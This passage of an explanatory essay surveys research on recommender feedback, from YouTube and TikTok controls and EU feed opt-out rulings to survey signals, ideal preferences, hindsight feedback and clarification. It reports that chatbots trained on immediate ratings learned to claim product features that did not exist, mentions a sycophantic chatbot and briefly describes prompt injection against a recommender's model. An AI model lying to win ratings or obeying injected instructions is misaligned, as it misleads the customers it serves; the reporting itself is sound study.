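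The experiment found that every button had some effect, but each prevented less than half of the recommendations it might reasonably have been expected to stop. This partly contradicts Mozilla's headline that people are right to feel that the controls change nothing. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3 per cent of those surveyed felt that the controls had no effect at all.

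People also gave more feedback when it took less effort. YouTube's own controls all needed at least two clicks, while Mozilla's button needed one. People who saw Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and those who didn't see it gave 37. That difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave a lot of feedback. Without them, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

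### Audits with simulated users

Some researchers use sock puppets, which are programs that pose as users. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had sock puppets watch many videos on one topic, which significantly increased that topic's share of the home page. Each sock puppet then repeatedly used a single method meant to remove the topic, such as pressing "not interested" or deleting videos from its history.

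This setup isolates the effect of a button better than Mozilla's could, because the program doesn't go back to watching videos on the topic, as a person might. It also gives the button the best chance of working, since few people would press it so persistently. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults. Of those who knew about one such button, 82.8 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. Mozilla's volunteers were less positive, but they may have been unusually dissatisfied, since they had chosen to install an extension called RegretsReporter.

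TikTok users have similar doubts about its "Not Interested" button, and some report that it fails to stop potentially harmful videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) audits TikTok's controls by copying a simulated user's account after its initial viewing, so that different controls can be tested on accounts with the same viewing history. The researchers caution that a change detected by an audit may still be much smaller than users expect.

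A recommender may also treat simulated users differently from real ones. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits three years later and got significantly different results. Small changes in the simulated user's interests or actions also affected the outcome. The researchers examined data that users can request under European privacy law and found that TikTok's recommender may ignore explicit actions in some audits. An auditor who pressed a button and saw no change might therefore wrongly conclude that the button does nothing for real people.

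Newer controls let a user edit the interests a service has inferred or describe the feed she wants in words. With these, the lawyer could have told his TiVo whether he objected to Korean programmes or to news. But a written request is still both a command and evidence of what the user wants. If she asks for less football during a bad season, the service has to decide how long to follow the request and whether watching a match later cancels it. Auditors could test these controls as Mozilla tested the buttons, by sending the request for some users and withholding it for others.

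### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a blunter override. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can change them. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of the accounts a user follows or a list of what is popular with everyone would satisfy this. Neither article sets a standard for how well a "not interested" button must work.

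A Dutch court applied the law to Facebook and Instagram in October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines* reports that when users switched away from the profiled feed, both apps went back to it as soon as they were closed. The court called this a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they would choose. It gave Meta two weeks to provide a simple way to opt out and ruled that the choice must last.

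An appeals court upheld the order on 10 March 2026. According to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, Meta had complied but planned to contest the preliminary ruling in full proceedings. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, though Bits of Freedom hopes it will eventually apply throughout Europe.

The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. A right to opt out can't solve this problem alone, because a feed without profiling can still scroll endlessly and play the next video automatically.

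Many people may lose little by opting out of the algorithmic feed, since users in the Twitter audit wanted almost as large a share of the tweets in the chronological feed as in the algorithmic one. But the algorithm may already have led a user to follow new accounts, as probably happened in the seven-week experiment on X, and those accounts will still appear in her chronological feed.

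## Feedback that says more about what users want

Removing profiling from a feed prevents the company from misreading users' behaviour, but also from learning from it. A company that wants to keep learning can look for better evidence of what users want. Some of that evidence is already in its records, and collecting the rest takes users' time.

### One rare click as an anchor

Twitter users could reject a tweet by clicking "See less often". People rarely use such buttons, but the click is hard to misinterpret. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used it to estimate how much every other action reveals about whether the user valued the tweet. They call the click an *anchor* because it ties the other actions to that value, which nobody can observe directly.

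They assume that nobody clicks "See less often" on a tweet she values. For any action, such as replying, it follows that:

share of those tweets that are unwanted = rejection rate among those tweets / rejection rate among comparable unwanted tweets

Nobody knows which tweets are unwanted, so Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with others that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the tweets in the first group and none in the second. Under that assumption, users' responses to the random notifications show how people treat tweets they don't want.

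Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm sends 10,000 notifications, of which 5,000 are unwanted, and people open 2,000. They reject 40 tweets, 20 of them after opening the notification. If people open 10 per cent of random notifications, they should have opened 500 of the unwanted ones. They rejected 20 of those 500, or 4 per cent. If they reject 0.4 per cent of the tweets they reply to, a tenth of that rate, then about a tenth of those tweets are unwanted and they value the rest.

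People often have to open a tweet to find out that they don't want it, and the estimates go badly wrong if the method ignores this. The rejection rate among all 5,000 unwanted tweets is only 0.8 per cent. Using that figure, half of the tweets people reply to would seem unwanted. So would 125 per cent of the tweets they open, which is impossible. Milli and colleagues had the same trouble with three days of real data from millions of users:

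| Action | Chance that the user values the tweet, ignoring the link between opening and rejecting | Chance when the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
| Follows a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |

The model starts from a 50 per cent chance that the user wants a tweet, so the middle column implies that clicking on the tweet suggests the user doesn't want it.

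The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user has done, her chance of clicking it depends on whether she values the tweet.
- It comes last, so it doesn't affect her other recorded actions.
- Once she clicks it, it means the same thing whatever she did beforehand.

A "favourite" would have been a poor anchor, because people also favourite tweets to save them for later or to end a conversation politely.

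The method doesn't require users to do anything new. A company could use the estimated chance that a user values an item in place of hand-picked weights, and recalculate it when the service changes. For example, when Twitter began playing videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest.

But Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates looked sensible, for instance whether a retweet counted for more than a click, and not whether people preferred the resulting recommendations. The estimate for replies suggests that this second test is needed, since Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on X matched people's values less well than likes did. If people who reply in anger seldom click "See less often", the method will treat their replies as evidence that they valued what angered them.

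### Asking about individual posts

The Twitter audit cited a workshop of platform experts as evidence that survey answers can help a company keep its users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes what those experts reported and how much of it public evidence supports.

A platform can survey a small random sample of users about a post, asking, for example, whether it was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers to predict what every user would say about every post, then adds the prediction to its ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Each survey takes only a few seconds and involves few people, and random sampling stops the most active users from dominating the results.

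The predictions are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Weak predictions can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the post with the highest prediction among 100 posts will score about half a standard deviation above average when people are asked about it.

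The evidence on retention is weaker than the audit's summary suggests. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence.

They found better evidence for *quality signals*, which score a post the same way for every viewer, for example by how much it resembles clickbait. Facebook removed some of these signals from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was slightly more active than other users, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before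 deciding whether to launch it, and a test that short would have missed both benefits.

Cunningham and colleagues don't suggest abandoning engagement as a signal. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. This doesn't mean the users were worse off, but it explains why companies would rather add other signals to engagement than replace it.

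### Recommending what people would ideally like to read

Asking users whether a post was worth their time invites them to think about it, but doesn't directly address the conflict between what they want and what they wish they wanted. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built separate recommenders for these two kinds of preference in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*.

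The researchers first had 898 people rate 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, people said how much they actually wanted to read the article, how much they would ideally want to, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. They then trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from the "now" and "later" answers about the other 42.

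In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the "now" and "later" questions about the 42 posts and received one of the remaining ten as a recommendation. The researchers chose that post at random, by the person's predicted actual preference, or by their predicted ideal preference. The recommender based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a post about a paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom these two recommenders would have chosen different posts. All rows except the first and last use a scale from 1 to 7.

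| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but valued them more, and said they would pay slightly more for them. In a simulation for the first group, the ideal recommender's articles scored 15 points higher out of 100 than the other recommender's on the ideal ratings, and only about 4 points lower on ratings of what people actually wanted.

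The first row of the table is less encouraging for a company. Of the people offered an ideal recommendation, 60 per cent declined it, expecting to get a randomly chosen article instead. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article anyway, so that the ratings would not come only from people who had liked the look of it. The differences were much the same whether or not people had chosen the article. On a real service, however, someone who turns down the finance tips doesn't read them, so she gets no benefit from them. She may pick up her phone instead, like the viewer in Anwar and colleagues' model who is offered only a documentary.

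The experiment also used a single article, an imaginary subscription and ratings given within minutes, so it can't show whether people would keep using such a service for months. Answering 84 questions to get one recommendation is more work than most users would accept. A video service could instead use what subscribers save and what they play, and ask only a sample of them about their ideals.

An ideal preference is closer to a considered preference than a click is, but it can still rest on bad information.

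### Feedback after the consequences are known

Someone who judges advice right after hearing it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots to show how much difference this makes.

In their main setting, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the customer has to ask. The researchers measured how well she did:

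| What the customer does | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys a product without the feature | −1 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product with the feature | Cheapest suitable price / price she paid |

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she leaves without buying one, so her utility is 0. A dishonest chatbot claims that one of them does, and she happily buys it, so her utility is −1. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, the dishonest chatbot may well get the better rating.

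As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. In the alternative, *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulated the customer's decision and what she would find out afterwards before giving feedback. The simulation can be imperfect and still remove the incentive to lie, but it must not depend on the chatbot's claims, so that promising 8K resolution can't make the simulated television any better.

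A language model played both customer and judge in training, so Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep or return the product.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
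| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why a company that relied on immediate ratings could miss the problem. The other rows are strong evidence that hindsight helps when a customer can soon check a simple fact. Many requests to chatbots don't involve facts that can be checked so easily. For example, a company would have to simulate years of family life to judge whether a woman was right to stop speaking to her sister, and the language model running the simulation might make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

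Hindsight also relies on a person's judgement after the system has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in judging a system by people's final preferences. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may look back on its advice with approval. Hindsight works better for televisions, because owning one is unlikely to change what counts as 8K.

Simulated hindsight takes none of the user's time, while real hindsight would require asking her again weeks later, when she may have forgotten the conversation or stopped using the service.

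### Treating an objective as evidence

Companies can also be more careful with the objectives they write. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the conditions she had in mind when she wrote it.

Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her objective on ground with only dirt and grass, so she doesn't think to mention lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her objective literally, it may drive into it. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so the lack of one in her objective is no evidence that lava is safe.

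Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this reasoning into a choice model for designers:

P(stated objective, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × average true reward from following the stated objective in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a more careful designer. The robot uses the formula to infer which true objectives could have led Alice to write the stated one. These objectives are similar for dirt and grass but differ widely for lava.

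Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe. Suppose each step costs 1 point. The short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. The robot thinks the lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. The short route is worth −4 on average and the detour −8, so a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst cases, −14 for the short route and −8 for the detour, and it takes the detour.

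In simulations, this robot avoided lava far better than one that took the objective literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to judge the terrain from 50 raw measurements. All the methods did worse when the objective depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

A video service could apply the same idea to minutes watched. If its designers chose that measure when the catalogue had only full-length films, the service should be careful about using it to rank short clips that play automatically. For this to work, the designers would have to record which conditions they had considered, and the set of possible objectives would have to include one close to the true objective.

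A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid a pot of gold if it has never seen one. A music service this cautious would never have recommended hip-hop to fans of funk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask follow-up questions, which have the drawback of interrupting people.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the usual place" for dinner, which could mean either of two restaurants. She gains 10 points from the right booking and none from the wrong one, and she loses 2 points if she has to answer a question.

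| Situation | Value of booking now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 70% sure, booking is final | 7 | 8 |
| Assistant 90% sure, booking is final | 9 | 8 |
| Assistant 70% sure, correcting it costs her 1 | 9.7 | 8 |

It should ask only in the first case. In the last case, she has to correct it 30 per cent of the time, which is less trouble on average than answering a question every time.

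*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user might mean and give each a weight. It then simulates how she would answer a possible question in each case and estimates how much her answer would improve what the assistant does next. The assistant asks the question if that improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Many earlier methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, which can waste the user's time on questions like her favourite colour, whose answer would tell the assistant something new about her without changing the booking.

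On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort.

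Language models played the users here too, and someone has to specify how much a question burdens the user, which probably varies a good deal between a quiet morning and the middle of a meeting. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains assistants to work within the amount of effort that users choose to spend. The training uses information missing from a request to judge whether a question was useful, but hides that information from the assistant.

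An assistant can rely on corrections only for mistakes that the user notices, such as arriving at the wrong restaurant. If it also expected her to correct flattery or faulty code, which she may not notice, it would ask her too few questions.

### Language models that ask about values

Language models can also generate questions about people's general preferences. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model generates open-ended questions for the user to answer or borderline cases for the user to judge.

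A language model that asks good questions may still be poor at inferring preferences from the answers. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a language model helps with the questions and a statistical model tracks what remains uncertain. Given the same series of questions, the statistical model predicted people's preferences better than a language model did. But the statistical model could handle only comparisons between two options, and open-ended questions worked far better when a language model made the predictions.

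*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses people's stated values to rank their feeds. A language model labels the basic values each post expresses, and the system reorders the user's X feed according to the weight she gives each value. For example, if she gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of 1, a post about a neighbour's kindness could move above one about a promotion.

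The researchers tested in a preregistered experiment whether people could tell such a feed from their usual one better than chance. This is a sensible first test, because the method fails if the labels are wrong or people don't understand the values. But someone can recognise a feed that reflects her values without wanting to read it.

Lazar and colleagues go further and propose giving each user a recommender that learns her goals in conversation and searches the open web for her. She could read and correct its description of her preferences, and it would not need a record of everything she clicked on. They present the system as untested and list problems that researchers would have to solve first. One is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the recommender's language model inside a web page, such as an order to rank that page first. A company could also add the technology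 to its existing tracking, and would then have both her clicks and her account of her goals.

### Whether stated preferences are any better

An obvious objection to all the designs that ask people what they want is that the answers are biased, scarce and easy to manipulate. Some evidence supports each of these claims.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the results. Participants in the platform workshop often got significantly different results when they asked whether a post made someone angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose wording that gets the results it wants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees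 have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the company used the survey partly to justify a decision it had already made.

Most people never change their settings, so an unchanged setting is weak evidence of what they want. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. Random surveys and questions from an assistant avoid part of this problem because users don't have to find a menu to answer them.

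People manipulate explicit feedback, for example by reporting posts to bury them. Platforms limit the damage by capping the effect of reports or giving less weight to users they don't trust. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because users can't choose which posts they are asked about. People can also manipulate the signals a platform takes from their behaviour. Cen and colleagues mention tutorials that teach people to "train" their feeds by changing what they do, so a company that ignored explicit feedback would still have to deal with strategic users.

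The objection therefore shows that stated preferences are a flawed proxy, but not that engagement is a better one. A company can use both, and how much it gains depends on how similar their errors are. In the earlier example of 1,000 videos with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring video had an average true value of about 2.3. Suppose those scores came from clicks, and that survey answers have errors of the same size. If the two sets of errors are independent, choosing the video with the highest average of the two scores raises that value to about 2.6. If the errors are identical, adding the survey doesn't change which video is chosen.

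Asking people what they want seems to catch some of the errors that engagement ranking makes with political posts on Twitter, since people said they didn't want many of the tweets it chose for them. But asking people how much they liked a sycophantic chatbot would have led to much the same mistake as measuring use, because they rated it more highly and were also more willing to use it again. A company could learn more by asking users a month later how things had turned out, for example whether they had made up with a sister they had argued with.
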